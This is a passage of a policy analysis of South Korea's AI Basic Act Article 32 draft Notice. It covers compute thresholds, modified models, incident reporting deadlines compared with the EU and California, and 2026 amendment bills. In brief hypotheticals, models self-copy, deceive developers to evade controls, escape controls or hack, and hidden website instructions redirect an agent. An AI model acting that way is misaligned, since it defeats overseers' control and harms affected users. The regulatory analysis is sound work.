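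Small deductions can decide whether Article 32 applies. Suppose a developer uses 1.03 × 10^26 operations, including 3 × 10^24 on a failed run and 2 × 10^24 on safety training. If it can exclude both, its total falls to 9.8 × 10^25, and it has no duties under the article. BSA fairly complains that the draft does not define "substantial contribution". The ministry has as much reason as the companies to want a definition, since a developer just above the threshold will look for things to deduct.

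### Who is responsible for a modified model

Article 3(1) of the draft places the safety duties on the developer of a covered AI and on any AI business operator whose "substantial modification" of an AI makes it covered. The operator then takes on all the Article 32 duties, including identifying, assessing and reducing risks throughout the AI's life cycle.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just short of the threshold, and a deployer then trains it further with 0.6 × 10^25:

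9.5 × 10^25 + 0.6 × 10^25 = 10.1 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26

If the extra training is a substantial modification and the AI meets the technology and risk conditions, the deployer has every Article 32 duty, although it did only about 6% of the training. The original developer, which did the rest, has none of these duties because its own model is still below the threshold.

The result changes if several companies modify the same base model:

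| What deployers do to the base model | Total compute | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| One adds 0.6 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 | The deployer |
| Two each add 0.3 × 10^25 to separate copies | 9.8 × 10^25 each | Nobody |
| One adds 0.3 × 10^25, then another adds 0.3 × 10^25 to the first one's version | 1.01 × 10^26 | The second deployer |
| Ten each add 0.6 × 10^25 to separate copies | 1.01 × 10^26 each | All ten deployers |

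With ten deployers, ten companies would have to assess largely the same model, while the original developer, which knows it best, would not. A developer could deliberately stop just below the threshold and leave the last part of training to its customers. If it secretly ran the whole project, the ministry could still treat it as the developer of the resulting models, since under the January guideline a company that outsources development can count as the developer, but the ministry could not do this if the customers were independent.

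However, few deployers train on this scale. If the base model has a trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token, the deployer in the first example would have to train it on another trillion tokens. An ordinary fine-tuning job might use 100 million tokens, or about 6 × 10^20 operations, so it would take more than 8,000 such jobs to bring this base model to the threshold. BSA warns that fine-tuning and continued training are routine activities that could trigger the duties, but routine fine-tuning will almost never do so through compute alone. The companies most likely to reach the threshold this way are those that retrain a very large open model on a huge amount of text, perhaps to improve its Korean. Some of them could be Korean companies whose own models are far below 10^26 operations.

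A deployer could more easily bring a model under Article 32 through the risk condition. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but the ministry accepts that it poses no widespread risk. If a deployer then fine-tunes it on records of successful break-ins and it becomes very good at attacking computer networks, Article 32 would cover it, even though the fine-tuning took hardly any computation. BSA does not discuss this case because it treats every AI past the compute threshold as covered. The government said in January that no existing model met all the criteria, although at least two had probably passed 10^26 operations, so deployers may already be able to bring some models under the article this way.

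### What makes a modification substantial

The draft does not define a substantial modification. The January guideline gives examples, such as changing a model's architecture or deploying it in a new setting that expands its use, but BSA points out that the draft does not explain how it relates to the existing guidelines. BSA's Korean response uses a word meaning "substantive" in its argument, but one closer to "considerable" when paraphrasing the rule. A brief fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards could be enough if the ministry means "substantive", whereas the size of the change may matter most if it means "considerable".

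The EU's AI Act does define "substantial modification", and Chio and colleagues include the definition in their guide. It means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The definition applies to high-risk systems, which go through such an assessment before sale. South Korea could not simply copy it for frontier AI, because a base model below the threshold has no earlier assessment under Article 32 against which to compare the modified version.

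The draft is also unclear about models that Article 32 already covers. Suppose a developer publishes the parameters of a covered model, and another company removes its safeguards and sells the result. Read literally, the rule on modification might not apply, because the model was already covered before the second company changed it. Yet removing the safeguards from a model above the threshold is at least as dangerous as adding a little training to one just below it. The ministry could argue that the altered version is a new AI, but stating this in the Notice would be safer.

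### Whether a modifier can assess training it never saw

BSA's main objection is that the company with the least information would bear the whole burden. It argues that a deployer that fine-tunes a model does not receive the base model's training data, architecture, evaluation results or known limitations, and so cannot assess risks that arose during the original training. CCIA (2025), another American technology trade association, had made a related point about the draft Decree. It complained that the law used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently, and asked the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that integrate it into services.

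The objection is strongest when a deployer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds a copy. It is weaker for open models, whose developers publish the parameters and architecture and often some test results. BSA also overstates how much a company needs to know about training to assess risk. A deployer could run the same hospital test as the Seoul company's red team without seeing any of the training data. But without that data, it would be much harder for the deployer to explain why the model gives dangerous help, or to find a dangerous ability that it had no reason to test for.

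The deployer may also not know how much compute the developer used to train the base model, because few developers publish this figure. If the developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, adding 0.6 × 10^25 would cross the threshold, and the deployer might take on all the duties of Article 32 without realising it.

BSA proposes limiting the deployer's duties to risks from its own modification. The deployer would not have to account for decisions made during the original training, and the base model's developer would not automatically be responsible for risks created by later modifications. BSA also wants the ministry to define "substantial modification."

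This division would be fair if both companies had duties, but in the example the base model's developer has none. The deployer would assess whatever changed in the last 6% of training, and nobody would have to assess what the model learned in the first 94%. If the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon because of something in the original data, the deployer could say that the risk did not come from its modification.

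A better rule would require the deployer to test the whole finished model but to document the earlier training only as far as it reasonably can. The ministry probably could not use the Notice to make the base developer help, because the Act's safety duties apply only to AI at or above the threshold. But the rule would give deployers a reason to choose base models whose developers share test results and compute figures.

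The EU would reach almost the opposite result in this example, leaving the safety duties with the original developer. That developer would already have them because its model is far above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, more than five times what the deployer used. The EU test looks at the size of the modification itself, while the Korean draft looks at the total compute, so a small addition can push a model over the Korean threshold.

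### What would count as a safety incident

The draft defines risk as the likelihood that someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights will be infringed, together with the severity of the potential harm. A safety incident is a case in which a malfunction of an AI "or a similar cause" turns a risk into reality or seriously harms public safety.

The Korean text of the risk definition adds that it applies throughout the AI's life cycle. This improves on the September 2025 draft, which Bae, Kim & Lee reported was limited to the use of an AI system and to technically foreseeable cases. The new definition, as BSA quotes it, has neither limit. If a model in training breaks into a hospital's computers and exposes patients' records, the developer can no longer argue that nobody was using the model yet or that the break-in was unforeseeable.

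It is less clear how serious a harm must be. In BSA's quotation of the draft, the word "serious" applies to harm to public safety but not to a risk that becomes reality. The January guideline was narrower because it required a significant impact in every case. BSA seems unsure how to read the draft. It first writes that reportable incidents clearly have to meet a high threshold of severity, but then warns that companies might have to report minor matters such as inaccurate output.

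The breadth of fundamental rights makes this worse. BSA notes that the rights in South Korea's constitution include equality, freedom of occupation, privacy, and the protection of honour and property. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 contains a false and damaging claim about a real person. That is 100 possible violations of honour a day and, at three reports each, more than 100,000 reports a year. The ministry surely does not want these reports, but a company's lawyers could not conclude from the definition alone that the company need not file them.

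BSA would replace the definition with a list of specific harms, such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. A list would be easier to apply, but this one would leave out fundamental rights. If a model leaked the medical records of 100,000 people and nobody suffered physical or financial harm, its developer would not have to report the leak. The ministry could keep such cases reportable by adding large leaks of sensitive data to the list, or by restoring the word "significant" from the guideline.

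BSA also asks whether an infringement of a person's "body" requires physical harm. This question arises partly from BSA's translation, since the Korean phrase means "safety of the body", or physical safety. However, it is still unclear how severe an injury must be.

A more important ambiguity is whether developers must report deliberate misuse. If a model competently helps a criminal attack a hospital, it has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The developer might call this a crime by a user and decide it has nothing to report. The ministry could reply that the model's safeguards failed, which is a kind of malfunction, or that misuse is a "similar cause". The argument about safeguards is weaker if the model had none against such requests. Since misuse is one of the main reasons to regulate frontier AI, the Notice should mention it.

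Near misses seem to fall outside this definition too, because it requires actual harm. For example, a model could copy itself to another computer without harming anyone if its developer deletes the copy in time. The developer should still record the event in its own risk management, but under Article 8(3) it would not have to tell the ministry within a day.

### Three reports in sixteen days

Article 8(3) of the draft requires a company with Article 32 duties to report a safety incident to the ministry in three stages:

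1. **Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident:** a report that it has occurred.
2. **Within 7 days of the first report:** a report on the initial response.
3. **Within 15 days of the first report:** a report on the results, with the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent the incident from happening again. The follow-up measures must include removing any remaining risk.

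BSA lists detailed contents only for the final report. The names of the other two reports suggest that the first can be a short alert and the second describes emergency measures, such as shutting down a function or blocking an attacker.

Suppose the Seoul company learns at 9 a.m. on 1 October that its model has helped someone disable a hospital's network. Its first report is due by 9 a.m. on 2 October. If it reports on 2 October, the second report is due on 9 October and the final one on 17 October. If it reports on the afternoon of 1 October, both later deadlines fall a day earlier, which slightly penalises the company for reporting quickly. Counting all three deadlines from when the company learns of the incident would avoid this.

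The Act requires a system for responding to incidents but does not require incident reports. BSA calls the reports an "additional" obligation but does not argue that the ministry lacks the power to impose them. A developer might make that argument in court, because a Notice can add duties only within the authority the Act delegates. The ministry would probably answer that reporting an incident to the authorities is part of responding to it. That is a reasonable reading, though the reporting duty would be more secure if the Act stated it.

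### BSA's objections and the case for early notice

BSA finds it unclear whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes that one has occurred, or confirms it. It wants the period to start only once the company confirms the incident. It also wants a longer deadline for the first report, in line with the EU and California, and no fixed deadline for the final one.

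Together, these changes could delay a warning by weeks. Suppose the Seoul company suspects on 1 October that its model helped with the hospital attack, confirms this after three weeks, and then has 15 days to report. The ministry might not hear about the attack until 6 November. The company would control much of the delay, because it decides how many people investigate and how much proof they need. A better compromise would be to start the reporting period when the company reasonably believes its model helped. This would spare it from reporting every customer complaint without letting it wait for a complete investigation.

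A frontier model may be part of hundreds of services, so a weakness that harms one hospital may also exist in software at many others. With early notice, the government could warn them, ask the developer to switch off a function, or help the police preserve evidence. An OpenAI model broke into a health portal in June 2026, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. ZDNet Korea reports that the Australian government thought OpenAI had disclosed too little information. If the portal had belonged to the Korean government and the model had met all three conditions, the draft Notice would have required OpenAI to submit a first report within a day of learning of the break-in.

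Early reports also have drawbacks. BSA argues that they take staff away from fixing the problem while an incident is still unfolding, and that many minor reports would make it harder for the ministry to find the important ones. The first concern is modest if the alert is only a few sentences long and the ministry accepts that some of it may turn out to be wrong. The second is a good reason to narrow the definition of an incident, but it has little to do with the deadline, because delaying trivial reports would not reduce their number.

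BSA also predicts that companies would look for fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. This would not reduce what they must legally report, because the draft counts any risk that becomes reality, whether or not the company had identified it. But a company could still hope that an incident would be harder to notice if nobody had been looking for it. The ministry could guard against this by comparing a company's incident reports with its earlier risk assessments and asking why it had missed a harm.

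BSA's objection to the final deadline is stronger. A company would have 15 days to find the cause, measure the harm, remove the remaining risk and plan how to prevent a recurrence. For a large model this may be impossible, since even its developer often cannot explain exactly why it gave a particular answer. Fixing the problem could also require retraining and a new round of tests. A company that has to submit a complete explanation by a fixed date may submit a superficial one. But BSA's alternative, "as soon as practicable", would let a company keep postponing its report. The ministry could instead require an interim report after 15 days and regular updates until the company has finished this work.

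A developer may not learn of an incident at a deployer's customer unless the deployer tells it, and BSA does not want companies to be liable for incidents they could not reasonably have known about. The draft already partly protects them, because the 24 hours start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. The bigger problem is that the information may never reach anyone with a duty to report it. If a hospital reports an incident to the firm that sold it a scheduling assistant, and that firm has not substantially modified the underlying model, neither the hospital nor the firm seems to have any duty under Article 8(3). The developer could solve this with a contract clause requiring its business customers to report incidents to it, and the Notice could make such a clause part of the incident response system.

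BSA's last request is that companies be allowed to use existing incident response frameworks when they remove remaining risks and prevent repeat incidents. It names the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework and ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard for managing security incidents. This would avoid duplicate work when attackers steal data or exploit a software flaw. The frameworks are less useful for incidents that involve no security failure, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice to thousands of people.

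In November 2026, US President Trump's AI task force recommended that federal agencies relax their policies on liability for cyber incidents to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents voluntarily, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Such relief addresses companies' fear that their reports will be used as evidence against them, which is one reason they stay silent. It could also work alongside a compulsory deadline, but the provisions of the Korean draft that BSA quotes include no liability relief.

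### Deadlines in California and the EU

BSA calls the 24-hour deadline "out of step" with comparable laws. California sets the same deadline only for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and gives developers 15 days after discovery to report others. New York will require reports within 72 hours.

For the EU, BSA cites Article 73 of the AI Act, which is the wrong comparison for Article 32 because it concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use for hiring. General-purpose models even have a different supervisor. Only the Commission's AI Office supervises them, while national authorities are mainly responsible for AI systems, according to *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Article 73 generally allows 15 days to report an incident. The limit is 10 days if someone may have died, and 2 days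 if an infringement is widespread or critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.

The closer equivalent is Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. It requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. The safety chapter of the code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved:

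- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. BSA's general point still holds after the correction, because the code also allows more time than the Korean draft at every stage. But the code does not support BSA's request for a final report with no fixed deadline.

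The laws differ as much in what they count as an incident as in how quickly they want to hear about it:

| Event | South Korea, draft Notice | California, SB 53 | EU, code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user attacks a hospital with the model's help, and one patient dies | 24 hours, if misuse counts as a "similar cause" | Probably no report | 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible; otherwise 10 days |
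| The model leaks thousands of medical records | 24 hours | Probably no report | 15 days, if the leak breaches laws protecting fundamental rights; 5 days if it is also a serious cybersecurity breach |
| During training, the model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but harms nobody | No report | 15 days, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 5 days if it copies its own parameters out; otherwise probably no report |

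California would probably not require a report of the hospital attack, because one death is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. Its law has separate categories for stolen model parameters and for loss of control, but neither covers a user asking the model for help.

California is stricter about a model that deceives its developer. Such deception is one of its four kinds of critical safety incident, even if it causes no harm, provided it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Korean draft would give the ministry much earlier warning of a leak or an injury, but it would not require developers to report this kind of deception, which may be the best advance sign that a developer is losing control of its model. The ministry could add it to the Notice as a separate category with a longer deadline, since no one would need emergency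 help and the developer would need time to work out what happened.

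## The 2026 review of the law and the bills to change it

The science ministry began to review the AI Basic Act less than ten weeks after it took effect. On 31 March 2026, the ministry launched a working group where industry, academics and civil society could formally discuss changes, according to Jenny Lee's MLex report *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* (2026). Lawmakers soon filed bills to change the act, including one that would let the state designate dangerous models directly.

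### Who is reviewing the law

The group had more than 40 members at its launch, Digital Today reported. Academic societies, industry associations, civic groups and the presidential council on AI strategy had nominated them. The ministry divided them into three subcommittees, one for academics and lawyers, one for industry and one for civil society. A plenary meeting would reconcile the subcommittees' conclusions. The group was to identify problems in the first half of the year and work out solutions in the second.

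BSA is a member of the group and says the group's remit includes Article 32. BSA quotes the ministry's explanation that earlier consultations had produced opinions the ministry could not act on without wider agreement or changes to the Act and the Decree.

In September a smaller team began turning the discussions into draft legislation. Lee Na-yeon's ZDNet Korea report *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) says the main group had 50 people by then and that senior members of its subcommittees joined the drafting team because written minutes did not fully convey what people had meant. The team is also considering AI agents, AI that controls robots and other machines, and the main issues in bills already before the Assembly. The ministry planned to pursue changes in the last quarter of 2026, after consulting other public bodies.

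The group does not appear to have published any findings on Article 32, and it may leave the most disputed points for others to decide. An official at the National Information Society Agency, the public body that runs the drafting work, told ZDNet Korea that the team might write two or more versions of an article if the subcommittees sharply disagreed on it.

### Three questions about Article 32

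BSA expected the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test, whether the duties attach to models or systems, and which companies should bear them. BSA argues that the draft Notice assumes answers to all three questions and so pre-empts the review.

| Question | Where the current answer comes from | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Is compute still the right test? | The Act requires a compute threshold; the Decree sets it at 10^26 | The Assembly could replace compute; the government could change the number |
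| Do the duties attach to models or systems? | The Act refers to AI systems | The Assembly; the ministry could clarify the term within limits |
| Who bears the duties? | The Act names AI business operators; the guideline and draft Notice narrow this down | The Assembly; the ministry could divide the duties within the Act's terms |

BSA's argument is weakest on the first question. The Assembly chose compute when it passed Article 32, so a Notice that explains how to count compute does not pre-empt anyone. If the Assembly later chose another test, the ministry would have to rewrite the Decree as well as the Notice.

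The argument is stronger on the third question. The draft would give a company that substantially modifies a model all of a developer's duties, but the Act doesn't require responsibility to be divided that way. Companies might sign contracts and hire staff based on a rule that the working group then advised the ministry to drop.

### Whether the Notice should wait

BSA wants the ministry to delay the Notice until the group finishes and the ministry settles any resulting amendments to the Act, and then to consult again on a revised draft. BSA says companies would otherwise prepare documents, risk assessments and reporting procedures twice.

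By contrast, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents many of Korea's own big companies, asked the ministry on 29 October to finalise the Notice quickly. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that the ministry had announced the draft in July, a month before BSA's response, and that a similar Notice on high-impact AI had been pending since March. The newspaper notes that companies cannot tell what to prepare without the two Notices.

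The difference may come from how much the Notice would burden each side's members. BSA's members include OpenAI, which could have to file incident reports within 24 hours under the Notice. Most of the federation's members are far below the compute threshold and would mainly gain certainty. The federation's request also covered the high-impact Notice, which probably matters more to its members.

BSA's timetable would leave Article 32 in force without the detailed rules it calls for until the Act is amended. Even if the working group reported in December, an amendment would need a vote in the Assembly, which took more than four years to pass the original Act. The ministry could instead issue the rules that any version of the article would need, such as those on the contents and timing of incident reports, and leave the rule on modified models until the review ends. Some companies would still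 have to revise their procedures, but probably not many, since few companies worldwide train models on this scale.

Another of the federation's 19 proposals could affect frontier AI more than the federation intended. It asked the ministry to treat AI that a company and its affiliates use only for their own work differently from services for outside customers, unless the AI is high-impact. The Act does not currently make clear whether a company that builds such AI for itself is an AI business operator. The federation had office tools in mind, but if the ministry exempted such AI from every duty in the Act, a developer could train a model well past 10^26 operations, use it internally for months to write code and run experiments, and have no duties under Article 32 until it offered the model to someone else. Meanwhile, the model could escape its controls, or a thief could copy it. The ministry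 could keep the Article 32 duties in place by excluding high-performance AI from the exemption as well as high-impact AI.

### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of compute is that developers can predict it. So a rule based on compute can apply while they are still choosing training data and deciding how to protect the model from theft, before anyone can test what the model can do.

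A compute threshold also spares small firms, because reaching it costs so much. Chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

At the same price, a threshold of 10^25 would cost about $14 million to reach, which a well-funded start-up could afford. How well a compute threshold protects small firms therefore depends on where it is set, and falling chip prices will weaken that protection unless the government raises the threshold.

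### How capable models can stay below the line

Park's objection that models gain much of their ability while answering is easy to illustrate. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations finds a way into a protected network in 1 of every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

With 300 attempts, the chance that at least one works rises to about 95%. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked can therefore make an unreliable model dangerous by paying for more answers. The model's training compute doesn't change, so it stays below the threshold.

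Distillation is a second way to stay below the line. A developer trains a small model, the "student", on text written by a larger "teacher". Suppose another company pays to have the Seoul company's model, with its 1.5 trillion parameters, write 5 trillion tokens, and then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on them:

- writing the text: 2 × 1.5 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^25
- training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24

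The total is 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold, even if the ministry counts the writing. The student would probably be less capable than the teacher overall, but it might come close in a narrow field such as programming. The student's total would not include the 1.8 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher.

Better algorithms have the same effect more gradually. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028.

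These objections matter less for the leading developers, who usually combine better methods with more compute. Their newest models will probably keep exceeding the 10^26 threshold. Models that reach the same ability a year or two later, at a fraction of the cost, are the most likely to fall below it.

How much that matters depends on the ability. If the ability is finding flaws in common software, companies may have used the first models that have it to fix those flaws before cheaper models arrive. If it is helping someone make a biological weapon, the tenth model is as dangerous as the first, and perhaps more so if its developer is small and has weaker safeguards. A compute threshold works best for finding the first model with a new ability, but poorly for tracking everyone who has that ability afterwards.

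### ITIF's case for testing performance

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove compute from Article 32. It argues that compute measures the resources used to build a model rather than the effects of using it, and cites Stanford researchers who found that compute does not reliably predict abilities or risks. A threshold suited to language models might miss powerful models that interpret images, while a lower one would include many harmless systems. ITIF also says that a little fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's impact, and that faster chips and more efficient algorithms soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

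ITIF proposes dropping the threshold and having the Korean AI Safety Institute test AI after release, mainly in fields where it can do the most harm. The institute would examine how models perform in hospitals, banks or schools, track failures and publish its findings. A model can seem safe in a laboratory and still give bad results when a doctor relies on it for a type of patient the developer never tested it on.

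This plan would make it easier for the institute to get access to foreign models. After a model's release, the institute could buy access like any other customer, although it still would not see the model's parameters or the version without safeguards. Hospitals and schools could also use the published results.

But testing after release is a poor substitute for Article 32 where one failure could be catastrophic. If a model can help someone make a weapon, the institute might discover this only after thousands of people have had access to it. If the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody could then withdraw every copy. Testing after release also would not help with a model that escapes its controls during training.

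ITIF also proposes no new trigger for the developer's own duties. Its tests would produce evidence too late to determine who must assess a model before release. The proposal would work better as an addition to Article 32, especially for models that the compute threshold misses because they were trained with less compute.

### Closing the gaps and choosing another test

Some researchers have tried to fix compute thresholds instead of abandoning them. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that can preserve or increase a model's abilities while reducing the training compute a law would count: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model answers.

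The Korean draft Notice would partly close the first three gaps, because it counts fine-tuning and would add a later company's training to the compute already used for the base model. It would do little about the fourth. When training ends, a regulator cannot add up the compute that future answers will use, because it depends on what users ask. But the regulator could require developers to test a model with as much computing time as a determined attacker could afford.

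Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher" model, is harder to deal with. If the ministry added the teacher's training compute to the student's total, any such student could pass 10^26 operations. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, so the rule could also catch class projects trained on web text. The ministry might count the teacher's compute only if its output made up most of the training data, but a developer could then mix in other text to stay below that share.

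Lawmakers could also choose a different test:

| Test | When the answer is known | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Capable models trained cheaply |
| Measured abilities | During or after training | Abilities that nobody tests for, or that the model hides |
| Size of the developer | Before training | Small firms with dangerous models |
| Designation by the state | Whenever officials decide | Models that officials do not know about |

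Japan is considering something close to the second of these. On 11 November, a government working group discussed a draft that would impose safety duties on companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* on the Japanese news site jpjj.jp (2026). Companies would report to the state, which could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties. Japan's current law allows the government only to investigate and give guidance. If the plan goes ahead, Japan will have to decide which tests measure performance and who runs them, and replace those tests as models become too capable for them.

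Tests of ability are closer to what a safety law is about, but a law cannot use their results to decide who has to run them. Without some simpler rule, either every AI company would have to test for dangerous abilities or none would.

That simpler rule could use the developer's revenue or research spending. Both are easy to check, and California already combines revenue with compute. But revenue is a poor measure of a particular model's capabilities, so a large retailer might have to file safety documents for a weak chatbot.

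A compute threshold is probably most useful as the first of two steps. It can determine who must run tests, and the results can then determine who has the full duties. Article 32 already has a similar structure, since a model above the 10^26 threshold is covered only if it also meets the risk condition. Its weakness is that a model below the threshold never reaches the second step, regardless of what is known about it.

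The government could reduce this weakness without the Assembly by lowering the threshold to 10^25 and relying on the risk condition to exclude harmless models. The ministry is unlikely to do this because it favors promoting AI over regulating it. If it did, it would have to explain the risk condition properly, because far more developers would depend on it. Covering dangerous models at any level of compute would require the Assembly to amend the Act.

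### The bills of Kim Sung-won and Kim Hyun

In a bill dated 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members proposed to let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Ahn Se-jun's iNews24 article *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026) describes the bill and mentions no compute threshold.

The sponsors argued that new high-performance models were making new kinds of national security threats real. They were especially worried about cyberattacks and wanted a response system to protect the country's critical infrastructure. Anxiety about access to such models was also high that summer. Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) reports that a US export control imposed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June spread fears that advanced AI had become a strategic asset, but it does not connect this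 to the bill.

The sponsors also said that the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper safety management for high-risk models. This complaint overlooks Article 32, but it is fairer as a description of practice, because the government believed in January that the article did not apply to any model.

Designation would cover dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. For example, the state could act if the AI Safety Institute found that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could disable a power grid. The European Commission can similarly designate models below the EU's threshold.

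A designation system also has the disadvantage that no duties apply until the state learns about a model and gathers evidence, which is hardest before release and hardest of all when the developer is a foreign company. Under Article 32, a developer has to apply the test to its own model even if no official has heard of it. The two would work best together, with automatic duties above a threshold and designation for exceptions below it.

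Ahn's account leaves out details that would determine the bill's effect. "Manage" could mean anything from asking for a safety plan to stopping a release. A fair system would also need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way for developers to challenge them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a designated model takes on the Article 32 duties or a separate set. Otherwise, a developer whose model qualified under both Article 32 and the bill could have to send similar documents to two offices.

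Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues had filed a bill on AI agents on 25 June. It would require companies to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, including security failures and malfunctions.

Suppose a travel company offers an agent that can read a customer's email and pay for bookings. Under the bill, the company might have to cap the agent's spending and prevent it from sending emails. It would also have to prepare for hidden instructions on a hotel website to forward the customer's messages. A model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could do real damage here, because the danger comes mostly from what the company allows it to do.

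Agents are also a useful case for the working group's question about models and systems. An agent's permissions belong to the finished product, so a rule on agents has to apply to systems. If the Assembly passed such a rule, it would have less reason to extend Article 32 to every product built on a large model.

The two bills were part of a larger group. Ahn counts nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One by Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI and to control the AI's access to their systems. Others concern training data, labels on AI-generated content, AI that assigns work to employees, and the protection of children. Several would reduce companies' duties. Kim Woo-young, whose 2024 bill had sought reports on high-risk models, now proposed exempting companies from labeling content if they used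 AI only for simple editing.

### The amendments already in force

The Assembly passed one set of amendments on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. Some applied from January, and the rest came into force on 21 July 2026 with matching changes to the Decree. They mainly promote the use of AI. Public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products when they buy goods and services. The draft Decree that Shin & Kim summarised in May let an industry association confirm which products qualify. The draft also set out how ministries could use a state investment fund to support AI start-ups, and who could get help with the cost of AI services, including disabled people, jobseekers and people over 65.

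None of this seems to have changed Article 32. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list for the amended Act, all three new articles are in the chapter on promoting the industry, and Article 32 keeps its old title. The list doesn't show the article's wording, but BSA described the same duties and conditions in August, a month after the amendments took effect. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer at Hwawoo, also describes the July changes as strengthening promotion of the industry.

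The amendments could still make Article 32 more important over time. If they succeed, more hospitals, schools and government offices will use AI, so a fault in one widely used model will affect more people.

### Where the bills stand

On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee. Ahn does not give the status of each bill. The bills by Kim Sung-won and Kim Hyun were probably still pending in early December, since in late September the ministry's drafting team was discussing the main issues in the pending bills and had not finished its own proposals.

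In November the presidential council on AI strategy adopted principles that will affect the bills' chances of passing. The council wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' existing duties instead of adding more. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by 19 October, compared with 170 in the entire previous four-year term, according to Kim Dong-won's ZDNet Korea report *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon took part in the council's meeting. In 2024, as head of LG's AI research institute, he had asked the Assembly for minimal standards.

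Kim Sung-won's bill fits the first of these principles because it would amend the existing Act, but it fits the second badly because designated developers would presumably have new duties. The council allowed an exception for quick legislation where misuse of AI poses a real danger to life, safety or fundamental rights and existing law cannot deal with it. The sponsors could argue that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power stations meet that description. Opponents could answer that the ministry should first try to use Article 32.

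The council also wants a separate law on defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act leaves out. The Assembly does not need to wait for that law before acting on a bill about national security, because the Act already covers a commercial model that criminals could use to attack a power station.

Another regulator, the Korea Media Communications Commission, is preparing a law to protect users of AI services that would compete with Kim Hyun's proposal. Researchers presented an outline of the law on 30 November. Seo Hyo-bin's iNews24 report *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) explains that it would require companies to keep AI agents within the authority users have given them, get confirmation before important actions, keep records and provide a way to stop an agent immediately. If an agent caused harm by acting without confirmation, the law would presume that the company was negligent. Fines for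 some violations would depend on revenue.

The outline overlaps with much of Kim Hyun's bill as Ahn described it, but goes further. Its drafters propose that the new law take priority on user protection and that companies not have to repeat equivalent steps they have already taken under the AI Basic Act. Companies at the event still feared duplicate rules. Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor, was more worried about delay. Agents had already carried out hacking on their own, and she expected the ministries to spend years just consulting one another.

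## Investigations, fines and the grace period in 2026

While the Assembly considers these bills, the ministry has to enforce Article 32 with the powers in the existing Act. It can investigate a developer, order it to correct a breach, and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it disobeys the order. The ministry has promised that for most of 2026 it will use these powers only in serious cases.

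### From a missing report to a fine

Suppose the Seoul company decides on 20 May that its model meets all three conditions, but never sends the ministry the documents due on 20 August. Enforcement would have three steps:

1. **Investigation:** Under Article 40, the minister can investigate after learning of or suspecting a breach, or after receiving a report or complaint, as Shin & Kim explain. Officials can demand data, visit the company and examine its records.
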